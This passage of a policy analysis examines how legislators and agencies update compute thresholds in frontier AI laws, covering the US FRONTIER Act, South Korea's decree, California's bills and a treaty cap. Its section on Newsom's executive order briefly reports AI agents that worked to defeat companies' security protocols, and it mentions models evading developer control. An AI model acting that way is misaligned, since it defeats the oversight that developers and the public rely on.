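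The bill has three tiers, and each tier keeps the duties of the ones below it. The money tests cover the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model, report serious safety incidents |
| Large | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, have an annual audit, register |
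| Very large | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain a licensed outside organisation to assess their risk controls |

Section 3(f) lets a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "by regulation increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds. The bill doesn't authorise a reduction below the numbers in the statute, and an agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. The review clause confirms this reading by requiring the Under Secretary, at least every two years, to decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the decision with its basis.

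Unlike many updating clauses, the bill states a target. The Under Secretary must choose the threshold best calculated to cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and to leave out the rest. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from certain causes, such as a model providing weapons help that isn't publicly available or evading its developer's control.

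This target conflicts with the one-way power, because a threshold tied to risk normally has to fall over time and the Under Secretary could only raise it. Suppose the Under Secretary finds in 2028 that models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations can give serious help with a biological weapon. To meet the target, the threshold should be no higher than that, but the Under Secretary could not set it below 10^26. The Under Secretary could publish a decision not to raise the number, but would then have to wait for Congress to lower it.

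The target is also one that no compute threshold can fully meet. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations that is more dangerous than Grok-3, which took more than twice as many. No threshold could cover the new model without also covering Grok-3. An Under Secretary could justify raising the threshold to spare harmless models, or leaving it in place to catch dangerous ones, depending on which goal they put first. A court would probably accept either decision if the reasons were good.

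The list of factors adds to this freedom, because some are reasons to lower the threshold and others are reasons to raise it. The factors include algorithmic and hardware efficiency, the cost of training, inflation and the expected effect on regulated companies. For the last factor, the bill refers to companies under sections 5 and 6, but the drafters probably meant sections 4 and 5, since section 5 covers only the very large developers and section 6 only makes the tiers cumulative.

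The clause has a similar error elsewhere, referring to definitions by letter although the bill numbers them. Judges could easily work out that "subsection (l)" means the twelfth definition. They might find it harder to decide whether the Under Secretary can reverse an earlier increase, for example by setting the threshold at 3 × 10^26 after a predecessor raised it to 10^27. The better reading is that the Under Secretary can, because the power is to increase the number "specified" in the statute, and 3 × 10^26 is still higher than 10^26. But a developer that had relied on 10^27 could argue that "increase" only allows the threshold to go up. After *Loper Bright*, the court would decide without deferring to the Commerce Department. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to the bill.

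A new threshold can't take effect until 180 days after the final rule is published, which is odd because the power only allows increases. A delay makes sense when a threshold falls, since newly covered companies need time to prepare. But an increase removes duties, and federal law normally lets an agency put a rule that relieves a restriction into effect at once. The delay does give Congress or a court six months to react, but a developer just above the old threshold has to keep complying during that time, even though the government has decided that its model isn't dangerous enough to cover.

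There are reasonable arguments for not letting the Under Secretary lower the thresholds. A developer that stays below 10^26 would know that only Congress could bring it under the law, so it could plan investment more easily. The lowest tier also has no minimum revenue, so lowering its threshold could suddenly impose duties on small companies and universities. And the sponsors evidently wanted a limited delegation, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking authority as "narrow".

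These arguments were stronger when training compute and capability rose together. McCandlish's post suggests that the bill's starting number may already be too high for its target. That number affects more than reporting, because the bill also lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations isn't a frontier model under the bill, so the Secretary couldn't use this power to suspend it, however dangerous it was.

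The states could do little to fill the gap, because the bill prohibits them from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risks at the frontier. Without that ban, a state could respond to efficient models by adopting a lower threshold of its own. The ban therefore makes the case for a federal power to lower the threshold considerably stronger. Limits on that power, such as a minimum company size, would protect small developers better than prohibiting any reduction.

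The Under Secretary would also have some influence through the counting rule, though less than the European Commission has. The bill counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other substantial modification". It doesn't mention the computation used to generate synthetic data or to train a larger model from which the developer distilled a smaller one. Section 3 gives the Under Secretary no express power to decide whether that computation counts. The Under Secretary may define a "substantial modification", but the bill describes such a modification mainly as a change in how a model is deployed. If Commerce issued guidance that counted synthetic data, a developer could challenge it, and the judges would again decide for themselves.

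The new office might also be slow to review the thresholds. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, it would have to finish three other sets of regulations, on safety frameworks, the licensing of outside assessors and modifications to models. The bill provides no dedicated funding for this work. The first threshold review would be due only after two years, when the threshold could already be far out of date.

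### The Great American AI Act draft and Anthropic's bill

Obernolte and Trahan had released a much longer draft in June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also from the U.S. House of Representatives. It defines a frontier model using a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations, with no provision for updates. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office mentions no power to change the thresholds either. The updating clause was therefore an improvement added between June and July, although it allows changes in only one direction.

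The June draft was also stronger because it would have written the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, into law with $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029. The centre would have monitored progress in AI and could have paid technical experts more than the normal government scale. The later bill lets an official change the threshold but doesn't provide the staff or money to study it. Combining the two would be better than either bill alone.

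The June draft also had a cruder way to force a review. Its ban on state laws about AI development would have expired after three years, giving Congress a reason to return to the subject. An expiry date doesn't determine who should change the threshold or how, but if Congress doesn't act, companies that want to avoid differing state laws lose the ban's protection. The FRONTIER Act's narrower ban has no expiry date.

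Anthropic began circulating a rival bill to lawmakers later in the year, and Politico published it on 16 October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls it "remarkably rigid". The bill would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for the evaluators who assess AI companies, or for what counts as a safe model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would override state laws on frontier AI, so only Congress could make the rules stricter. Hashim's criticism concerns those standards, not the compute threshold. But a power to update the threshold only changes which developers the law covers. If nobody can update what those developers must do, a better threshold only brings more of them under duties that may be out of date.

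Anthropic has said it will revise the bill, mainly its wording on state laws, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The company's own June policy framework defines coverage differently from the FRONTIER Act. It starts at 10^25 operations but applies only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. With a similar size test in the lowest tier, Congress could let an official lower the compute threshold without much risk to small firms. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would never allow the Under Secretary to adopt 10^25.

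### South Korea's presidential decree

South Korea leaves the number entirely to the executive. Its AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024, took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 applies to AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches a level set by presidential decree. The businesses responsible for these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The act sets no starting number or range, and doesn't specify whether the level should rise or fall over time.

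The decree that took effect with the act set the threshold at 10^26 operations and added two conditions that a system must also meet. The system must use the most advanced AI technology of its time, and it must pose risks that could widely and seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights.

The second condition adjusts to some extent as technology advances. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations is covered while its technology is among the most advanced, and it can leave the category later without any change to the decree. This addresses the problem of old models accumulating above a fixed threshold. It doesn't help with efficient models, because a system trained with 5 × 10^25 operations fails the first condition even if it is the most capable in the world. A developer can calculate whether its model meets the compute condition, but it can't be as sure about the other two because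 they require judgement.

To change the decree, the Ministry of Science and ICT prepares a draft and consults other ministries. It normally publishes the draft for at least 40 days of public comment. After a regulatory review and a legal check by the Ministry of Government Legislation, the draft goes to the cabinet, and the president then promulgates it. New duties normally take effect at least 30 days later. The ministry opened the comment period on the original decree on 12 November 2025, and the decree took effect 71 days later. Officials had already shown a draft in September, so the whole process took longer than 71 days.

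The National Assembly doesn't vote on a decree. The ministry has to send it to the responsible committee, which can report that it conflicts with the act but can't veto it. European legislators have more control because they can block a delegated act. A Korean company's main protection is the courts. The constitution allows a decree only on matters that an act has delegated with a specific scope, so a company could argue that a delegation with no range or target is too open. This argument would probably fail because the Constitutional Court accepts looser delegations on technical subjects that change quickly.

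The ministry can move the threshold in either direction, which the FRONTIER Act would not allow. But South Korea's act ties the duty to cumulative training compute, so a decree could not replace compute with a benchmark score. Within that limit, the most useful change would be to lower the first condition to 10^25 and keep the other two. The decree would then cover efficient frontier models, and the advanced-technology requirement would still exclude most of the older and weaker models that Europe's 10^25 threshold covers.

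## Expert bodies: advice, approval or decision

In South Korea and under the FRONTIER Act, officials choose the compute threshold, and experts are among the people they may consult. A legislature can give experts a stronger, formal role by having them advise whoever decides, approve or reject a number that an agency proposes, or set the number themselves. California has examples of all three. A 2024 bill provided for approval, a 2025 law provides for advice, and a proposed ballot initiative would let a new commission decide.

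| Power | What the body does | What it needs most | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommends a number to a legislature or agency | Good data and a decision-maker who has to respond | Nobody acts on the advice |
| Approval | Accepts or rejects an agency's number | Staff who can check the agency's work, and a deadline | It approves everything, or it blocks a change and leaves an outdated number in force |
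| Decision | Sets the number | A clear target, secure terms of office and the power to demand developers' figures | It makes political choices without a mandate, or the government replaces its members |

### What experts need in each role

Advisers can propose the widest range of changes. A regulator can use only the powers in its statute, but someone advising a legislature can recommend replacing compute with a different measure. Advisers also need less legal protection, because a politician who dislikes their advice can ignore it. One simple way to make advice harder to ignore is to require decision-makers to explain why they departed from it. Under Britain's Climate Change Act, ministers must publish their reasons if they set a carbon budget at a different level from the one their advisory committee recommended. This works less well when the advice goes to a legislature, because nobody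 can force a legislature to act.

A body with a power of approval needs its own analysts. Suppose an agency wants to lower a threshold from 10^26 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP because it estimates that training has become five times as efficient. A board that meets a few days a year can ask how the agency reached that figure, but it can't produce its own estimate without staff and confidential data. It will probably either trust the agency or ask for more study. More study delays the change, and a capability threshold drifts by about another factor of three in six months.

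An expert body needs a clear target most when it makes the decision itself. The usual model is the Bank of England, where a committee of nine has set the interest rate since 1997. The government chooses the inflation target, currently 2%, and the committee chooses the rate that should meet it. Published inflation figures later show whether it succeeded. A committee setting compute thresholds would get much weaker feedback. If it had to set the threshold at the level where models can help with a biological weapon, and no attack happened, nobody could tell whether the threshold was right or the danger had always been small.

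Suitable people are also scarce. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's law, lists 13 writers and five advisers. By the time it came out in November, one writer had moved to Anthropic, one adviser to OpenAI, and another writer to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports. A strict conflict-of-interest rule would exclude many of the people best able to judge a compute figure, while a loose one would let regulated companies help choose it.

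### SB 1047: an agency proposes and a board approves

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have divided the work between an agency and a board. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). By 1 January 2027 and every year after, the state's Government Operations Agency would have had to issue regulations updating two compute figures. One was the 10^26 operations that brought a new model under the bill. The other, initially 3 × 10^25, applied to models made by fine-tuning a covered model. The bill's separate inflation adjustment applied only to its dollar amounts.

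The regulations could not take effect until a new Board of Frontier Models approved them, as the California Legislature's digest of the bill also states. The board would have had nine members:

| Who appoints | Seats |
|---|---|
| The governor, with Senate confirmation | Five: one each from the open-source community and the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety, and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure |
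| The Speaker of the Assembly | Two academics with expertise in AI |
| The Senate Rules Committee | Two, with no stated qualifications |

On paper the members were independent. They could not take instructions from anyone or have a financial interest in a company that the board regulated, so the industry seat would probably have gone to someone from a smaller company or someone who had left a large one and sold their shares.

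Their tenure was much weaker. Members could serve for up to eight years in a row, but whoever appointed them could remove them at any time. The governor's five appointees were a majority, so a governor who opposed a new threshold could have dismissed them and nominated others, subject only to the Senate's confirmation. The governor could also appoint and dismiss the board's executive officer. The board was part of the agency whose regulations it had to approve.

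The bill required the definition to apply to models posing a significant risk of causing or enabling critical harms, such as mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon. A threshold set for that purpose should normally fall as training becomes more efficient. But one of the factors the agency had to consider was the compute used for "covered models" that someone had identified as dangerous, and a model was covered only if it was already above the threshold.

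Suppose testers had found four dangerous models, trained with 5 × 10^26, 3 × 10^26, 2 × 10^26 and 6 × 10^25 operations. Under this factor, the agency would have counted only the first three and could have concluded that the threshold could safely rise to just under 2 × 10^26, even though the fourth model was the best reason to lower it. The agency could still have cited that model under its general duty to reflect technological developments, but a company challenging the regulation would have pointed to the factor's narrower wording.

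The bill also had no rule for a regulation that the agency had adopted but the board had not yet approved. If the agency did not "adopt" a regulation before January 2027, the original figures remained in force until it did. Read literally, this provision would have let the original figures lapse before the new ones took effect, leaving no compute threshold. A court would probably have avoided that result by reading "adopted" as "adopted and approved". But a delay between adoption and approval was quite likely, because the bill gave the board no deadline. A clause that requires approval should keep the original figures in force until the new ones take effect, and should specify what happens if the board never votes.

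### How SB 53 lost its rulemaking power

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of researchers for advice, and they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047, used their recommendations for a narrower transparency bill, SB 53.

The July version of SB 53 had no expert board and instead let the state's Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that month. The bill set an initial threshold of 10^26 operations. The Attorney General could update the definition by January 2027 and annually after that, so that it applied to well-resourced developers at the frontier. The Attorney General did not have to do so, and without a regulation the threshold would have stayed at 10^26.

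This power had a limit that other drafters could copy. Without a new law, the Attorney General could not regulate developers that had fewer resources or were well behind the frontier. An Attorney General who concluded that these developers could also create substantial catastrophic risk had to send the Legislature a proposal promptly. A regulation could thus have extended the law to a rich company that built a leading model with 6 × 10^25 operations, but not to a start-up that copied the model a year later.

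The power had been removed by September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the amended bill lists the removal among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. Other changes raised the revenue test for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it. Because the removal was a political concession, it is not evidence that legislators had compared the two methods and found advice better.

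Instead of that power, the enacted law requires an annual report from the California Department of Technology. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the department can recommend changes to the definitions, but only the Legislature can adopt them. The enacted law also drops the duty to warn about smaller developers. It keeps a legislative finding, quoted in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need more legislation, but it makes no one responsible for announcing when that happens.

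### The five factors and the first report

The Department of Technology is an odd choice of expert body, since its main work is approving and overseeing the state's own computer projects. It has to review three definitions. A "frontier model" should be at the frontier of AI development, a "frontier developer" should be at the frontier too, and a "large frontier developer" should be well resourced. The California Department of Technology's web page on the review sets out five things it must take into account:

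- Similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations. If a federal law or regulation defines the term, the department must align with it as far as the purposes of California's law allow.
- The views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.
- How early a developer can tell whether the law will cover it, preferably before training or deployment begins.
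- How simple that is to work out.
- Whether people other than the developer can verify the answer.

The last three items favour training compute over capability tests, which nobody can run before a model exists. They don't help to choose a particular number, since 10^25 is as easy to calculate in advance as 10^26. None of the five items covers how dangerous the models on either side of the threshold are, or the cost of complying. The department's general instructions to assess recent evidence and reflect the scientific literature allow it to consider both, but a report could easily satisfy every item on the list without addressing the hardest question, how dangerous the models are.

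The federal factor could hold the number in place. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act with its threshold of 10^26, the department would have to recommend the same figure unless it could show that doing so conflicted with the purposes of SB 53. It could make a reasonable case. The law is meant to cover models at the frontier, and Sam McCandlish's post about Anthropic shows that some of those took less than 10^26 operations to train. (The FRONTIER Act would also override much of SB 53, which would make the recommendation less important.)

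The department has poor access to data. It tells people who submit public comments not to include confidential or proprietary information. SB 53 requires a transparency report for each new frontier model, with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses, but doesn't require the report to include training compute. Large developers send confidential summaries of some risk assessments to a different body, the Office of Emergency Services. The department will therefore have to rely mainly on public estimates and whatever developers choose to disclose.

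The first report is due on 1 January 2027. California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists another every January after that, with no end date, and shows none filed so far. The department stopped accepting comments on 1 June 2026, six months before McCandlish's post. It can still use the post because it must assess recent evidence, but the post appeared only four weeks before the report is due.

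Even a clear recommendation would take a long time to become law. California bills usually take effect the January after they pass (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). A bill passed in 2027 would change the threshold in January 2028, 19 months after the department stopped taking comments and on the day its second report is due. A bill can take effect sooner if two-thirds of legislators support an urgency clause.

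### The expert-advised review of November 2026

Without waiting for the department, Newsom signed an order on 18 September 2026 for a faster and broader review of the state's AI safety laws. The preamble to *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) refers to apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, and to AI agents that worked to defeat companies' security protocols. According to Moses, the order asked for recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors based inside companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. The recommendations were due within about two months.

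The Government Operations Agency wrote the report after consulting the Office of Emergency Services and a group of outside experts. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California's announcement, names four of the experts: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The agency published the report on 18 November, so advice can arrive quickly when a governor has asked for it and is waiting to use it.

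The recommendations listed in the announcement concern what developers must do, and none would raise, lower or replace the 10^26 line. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. It could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and it could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

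These changes would alter the importance of the compute threshold but not its value. A standard that applies to every AI company needs no compute threshold, and it would cover an efficient model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, which SB 53 does not cover. But it would also apply to very small companies, and legislators who want to spare them the cost of repeated testing will need some size cutoff. If they reuse the definition in SB 53, the new duties will not cover the efficient models that the law already excludes.

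A cap on recursive self-improvement is harder to keep up to date than a compute threshold. Somebody has to decide how much of the research an AI system may do before the limit applies, and revise that decision as laboratories automate more of their work. Nobody has a measure of this as simple as counting operations. Whichever body gets the job will need regular access to companies' internal data, which the Department of Technology lacks even for compute. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the Legislature and his successor will decide whether to create these powers.

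### New York and Illinois

California's advisers have no authority in other states, but their conclusions matter in New York and Illinois because those states use the same definition. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws all three states have enacted on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI. New York and Illinois also wrote the compute threshold into their statutes, so each state's legislature can change its own threshold by amending the law.

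New York's RAISE Act originally covered models whose training compute cost at least $100 million, as well as models distilled from larger ones. In March 2026 legislators removed both provisions and adopted California's wording, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Amending the law directly was quick in this case because the governor and legislators could copy California's text. Dropping the rule on distilled models also made the law less likely to cover efficient models.

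Matching definitions are convenient for companies and make each state more reluctant to change its threshold alone. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25 and the other states did nothing, a developer whose model was trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would have duties only in California. Industry groups would cite that difference as an argument against the change. Matching definitions could also speed up a correction, because a well-argued report from California's Department of Technology would give legislators in New York and Illinois most of what they needed to amend their own laws.

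### Bodies that would set the definition themselves

The Center for Data Innovation wants to avoid such differences with a single federal definition. Michelle Lopes Maldonado proposes that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to develop a "dynamic definition" of frontier models. The definition would depend on capabilities relevant to the risks that the laws address. CAISI would update it regularly and would have to consult the private sector.

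CAISI is a sensible choice on technical grounds, because it tests models for dangerous capabilities and so sees evidence that a state technology department doesn't. A definition based on capabilities would also cover efficient models. Like capability benchmarks in Europe, such a definition would work best alongside a low compute threshold to identify which models developers should test.

The proposal leaves open whether CAISI's definition would bind anyone. If Congress passed a statute adopting CAISI's definition of "frontier model" and any later changes to it, CAISI would be deciding which models the law covers, and would need the legal procedures and limits of a regulator. If CAISI only published a recommended definition, it would be an adviser. The difference would also matter in California, where the Department of Technology has to align with a definition in a federal law or regulation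 but only has to take federal guidance into account.

CAISI's lack of independence is a bigger problem. It has no statute of its own, and in June 2025 the Commerce Secretary changed its mission and its name, which had been the AI Safety Institute. An administration that wanted fewer companies covered could tell it to write a narrower definition. Maldonado names only the private sector as a group to consult, though the regulated companies already have the most information and the most money at stake. Congress should at least require CAISI to consult outside researchers too and publish its reasons, and give its director a fixed term.

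A proposed ballot initiative in California, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, would go further and let a commission change the threshold itself. One of the initiative's several tests of a company's size is training an AI system with more than 10^26 operations "or the adjusted threshold set by Commission regulation". In January 2026 the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California's legislators on costs, reviewed a measure that would create an independent AI Safety Commission. That commission would also define how capable a company's systems must be for the company to be regulated.

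A commission that controls both the compute number and the capability test could respond to efficient models on its own. It could also extend its authority to many more companies by changing a definition. That expansion would be harder to correct if an initiative created the commission than if an ordinary law did, because California's legislators generally can't amend a voter-approved statute unless the initiative allows it or voters approve the change. Voters should hesitate to give a commission both powers without a stated target and limits on the numbers.

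### Who could change a cap set by treaty

Governments that agreed to a worldwide cap on training would also have to choose whether experts advise or decide, with the added difficulty that any government could leave the agreement. A cap such as the 10^24 FLOP limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have to keep falling as training became more efficient.

Most treaties change too slowly to keep AI compute thresholds up to date. An amendment usually binds only the countries that ratify it, and ratification can take years. The best-known exception is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its parties can change the limits on chemicals already covered through "adjustments", which bind every party without ratification. Adding new chemicals requires an amendment.

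| Step | Montreal Protocol adjustment |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Panels of experts assess the science, the environment, technology and costs at least every four years |
| Proposal | The secretariat sends it to all parties at least six months before they meet |
| Decision | The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting |
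| Effect | Binding on all parties six months after formal notice, unless they choose another date |

The procedure worked quickly by the standards of treaties. The original Montreal Protocol required developed countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. Adding a new group of chemicals has been much slower. The parties agreed in 2016 on the Kigali Amendment, which covers hydrofluorocarbons, but the United States did not ratify it until 2022.

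The Montreal Protocol's expert panels only advise governments, which make the decisions. Governments accept being outvoted by other governments partly because the experts can't bind them. Much of the panels' knowledge of substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals has come from engineers in industry, and companies that had developed substitutes stood to gain from a faster end to CFCs. Few companies would have a similar reason to support a compute cap, since no leading developer would sell more because the cap was lowered. Experts advising on a cap would therefore need a legal right to inspect training runs, whereas the ozone panels could rely much more on published science and willing companies.

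Delay would be the greater obstacle. An adjustment would require six months' notice and another six months to take effect, so it would take at least a year even if the parties agreed at their first meeting. By then the cap would be about ten times too high at the central efficiency estimate. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows changes to its lists of chemicals without a meeting if no country objects within 90 days, but one objection sends the change to a full conference. In October 2018, three governments proposed adding some Novichok nerve agents, and the change took effect in June 2020.

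A treaty could avoid much of this delay by scheduling reductions in advance, as the Montreal Protocol does for each group of chemicals. For example, the cap could fall by a factor of three every six months unless the parties voted to stop it. The cap would then keep falling if the parties deadlocked, whereas a deadlock under a fixed cap would leave dangerous training runs legal. The experts would report whether efficiency was improving faster or slower than the schedule assumed. In an emergency, a standing council could be allowed to speed up a reduction for a few months, until the parties confirmed or reversed the change.

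Loosening the cap should be harder than tightening it, because countries can later raise a cap that is too low but can't untrain a dangerous model that a high cap allowed. But if a simple majority could lower the cap and only a near-unanimous vote could raise it, the countries with the most chips might expect to be outvoted repeatedly, and refuse to join or eventually withdraw. The Montreal Protocol's double majority is a useful compromise. For AI, it would require separate majorities among countries with large AI industries and among all the others. If the first group contained only the United States and China, a majority would require both, so either could veto any change, including a reduction that the evidence clearly supported. Scheduling reductions in advance would also help here, because a veto could then block a faster reduction but not the one already agreed.

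## How fast and how predictably each route moves

Every route for changing a compute threshold takes some time, and treaties are not the only slow one. A delay does more harm when the AI models the threshold is meant to cover are changing quickly.

### Turning months into drift

Suppose the target moves by a factor of g each year, and a new number takes L months to bind developers. By then the threshold is off by:

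drift = g^(L/12)

The error in the threshold compounds, so doubling the delay squares it. If g is 4, a six-month delay puts the threshold off by a factor of 2, a one-year delay by a factor of 4, and a two-year delay by a factor of 16.

The table converts realistic delays into drift at 4× a year and at 10× a year, Ho's best guess for algorithmic efficiency. The delays are rough estimates, counted from when new evidence appears and assuming that work on it starts at once.

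| Route | Realistic time | Basis for the estimate | Drift at 4× a year | Drift at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, applied every quarter | 1 to 4 months | Up to three months until the next update, then 30 days' notice | 1.1 to 1.6 | 1.2 to 2.2 |
| EU delegated act | 9 to 18 months | Six to twelve months of preparation, then three to six for objections | 2.8 to 8 | 5.6 to 32 |
| US agency rule | 12 to 36 months | The Commerce Department took over ten months just to propose its 2024 reporting rule | 4 to 64 | 10 to 1,000 |
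| Advisory report, then a statute | 19 to 31 months | California's timetable if the first bill passes, or if it takes another year | 9 to 36 | 38 to 380 |
| Statute alone | 8 to 36 months, or never | The EU's Digital Omnibus took eight months from proposal to law | 2.5 to 64 | 4.6 to 1,000 |

The routes' time ranges overlap a lot. European legislators amended other parts of the AI Act in less time than a delegated act would probably need, because they wanted the changes badly enough. A formula also loses much of its speed advantage if it runs only once a year, as the merger formula does. Just before each update, its number is up to 13 months old. A compute threshold on the same schedule would drift by a factor of 4.5 at the slower growth rate and 12 at the faster one.

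In practice, officials do not start a revision immediately. If they review the threshold every R months and the procedure takes L months, the threshold in force just before each change is based on evidence that is R + L months old. With a yearly review and a nine-month procedure, the evidence is 21 months old, and the drift reaches a factor of 11 if growth is 4× a year, or 56 if it is 10×. Reviewing every six months reduces the age to 15 months and the drift to 5.7 or 18. Keeping the yearly review but cutting the procedure to three months would have the same effect, but legislating for an extra review is usually easier than legislating for a faster procedure.

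Officials can also compensate for a delay by aiming ahead, choosing the number that will be right when it takes effect. The error then depends on the forecast:

error = (actual g ÷ assumed g)^(L/12)

Assuming a growth rate in advance works well for a threshold that follows the largest training runs. If officials assume Epoch AI's 5× a year and the true rate is 4× or 6×, the threshold is off by a factor of about 1.5 after two years. The approach works badly for a threshold tied to a capability. If officials assume 10× a year and the true rate is at either end of Ho's range, 2× or 50×, the threshold is off by a factor of 5 after one year and 25 after two. A capability threshold therefore needs frequent correction even if the procedure is fast. The largest runs can also depart from their trend, and publicly known runs have not grown since Grok 4.

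### How the US chased the supercomputer

The closest precedent is a set of American export controls. From the early 1990s to 2006, companies needed a licence to sell computers above a certain speed to countries such as China, Russia and India. Officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a figure engineers calculated from a machine's design instead of timing it at work. Training compute is not a measure of speed, but officials faced the same difficulty of keeping a fixed number in line with a fast-moving technology.

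They had a fairly clear target. *High Performance Computers* (2002), a chapter of a Commerce Department report, explains that the limit should be just above what risky buyers could easily get from non-American sources, because a lower limit would only cost American companies sales.

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, gives most of the history. The table shows the limits in MTOPS. Those from 1996 onward apply to China, Russia, India and about 50 other countries.

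| Announced | Licence needed above, civilian buyers | Licence needed above, military buyers | Advance notice needed above (in force from) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 | – |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 | – |
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 (February 1998) |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | 6,500 (January 2000) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | 12,500 (August 2000) |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 (February 2001) |
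| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 85,000 (March 2001) |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | 190,000 (March 2002) |

The limit rose nearly a thousandfold over ten years, about doubling each year. For comparison, engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, and by 2004 most new desktop computers were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS.

The changes came at uneven intervals. After the 1996 rules took effect, officials left the limits alone for three and a half years, then announced five increases in 30 months. In July 1999 the Clinton administration promised to review the limits every six months, and it kept to that schedule fairly well until it left office. The next change came a year later, and the one after that took another four years.

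The Commerce Department published its rule about ten weeks after the White House announced an increase in August 2000, and nine days after the announcement in January 2001. It could move quickly because export rules count as a military and foreign affairs function, which exempts them from notice and comment. An agency setting thresholds for AI safety duties would probably not have that exemption.

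### The waiting period

Congress slowed part of this process on purpose. Under a 1997 law, exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the countries in the table. If Commerce or one of three other departments objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The president could raise the notification level only after sending Congress a report justifying the change and waiting 180 days.

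The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) raised the licence limit to 28,000 MTOPS in October 2000, but because of the wait, the notification level had to stay at 12,500 until 26 February 2001. By then the government had already raised the licence limit again, to 85,000. Congress had meanwhile cut the wait to 60 days, so the notification level rose to match it on 20 March, according to the Federal Register (2001). The notification level that took effect in February, after a six-month wait, therefore applied for only 22 days.

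When computer speeds doubled each year, a 180-day wait left an export limit out of date by a factor of 1.4. At Ho's central rate, the same wait would leave a capability threshold out of date by a factor of 3.1, and even a 60-day wait would leave it out by 1.5. Waiting was the cautious choice for export limits, because a late increase kept controls too strict for a while. But a cap on AI training has to fall over time, so a late reduction leaves dangerous runs legal.

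### What the auditors found

Congress's audit office, GAO, reviewed these increases repeatedly and worried more about their justification than their speed. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), officials relied in 1996 on a Stanford University study which concluded that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control. GAO found no empirical evidence for that conclusion in the study. Officials also couldn't explain why they had set the limit for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS if they believed it.

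The later increases were no better supported. The president's August 2000 report to Congress had to cover every military use of computers up to the new limit. It covered 22, although a government-sponsored study listed 172 (GAO, *Export Controls*, 2000). Defense officials said they didn't have the resources for their own review. The government had also based its limits on the processors that manufacturers said they would mass-produce next, not on actual sales, according to testimony by a GAO official (Johnson, *Export Controls*, 2000).

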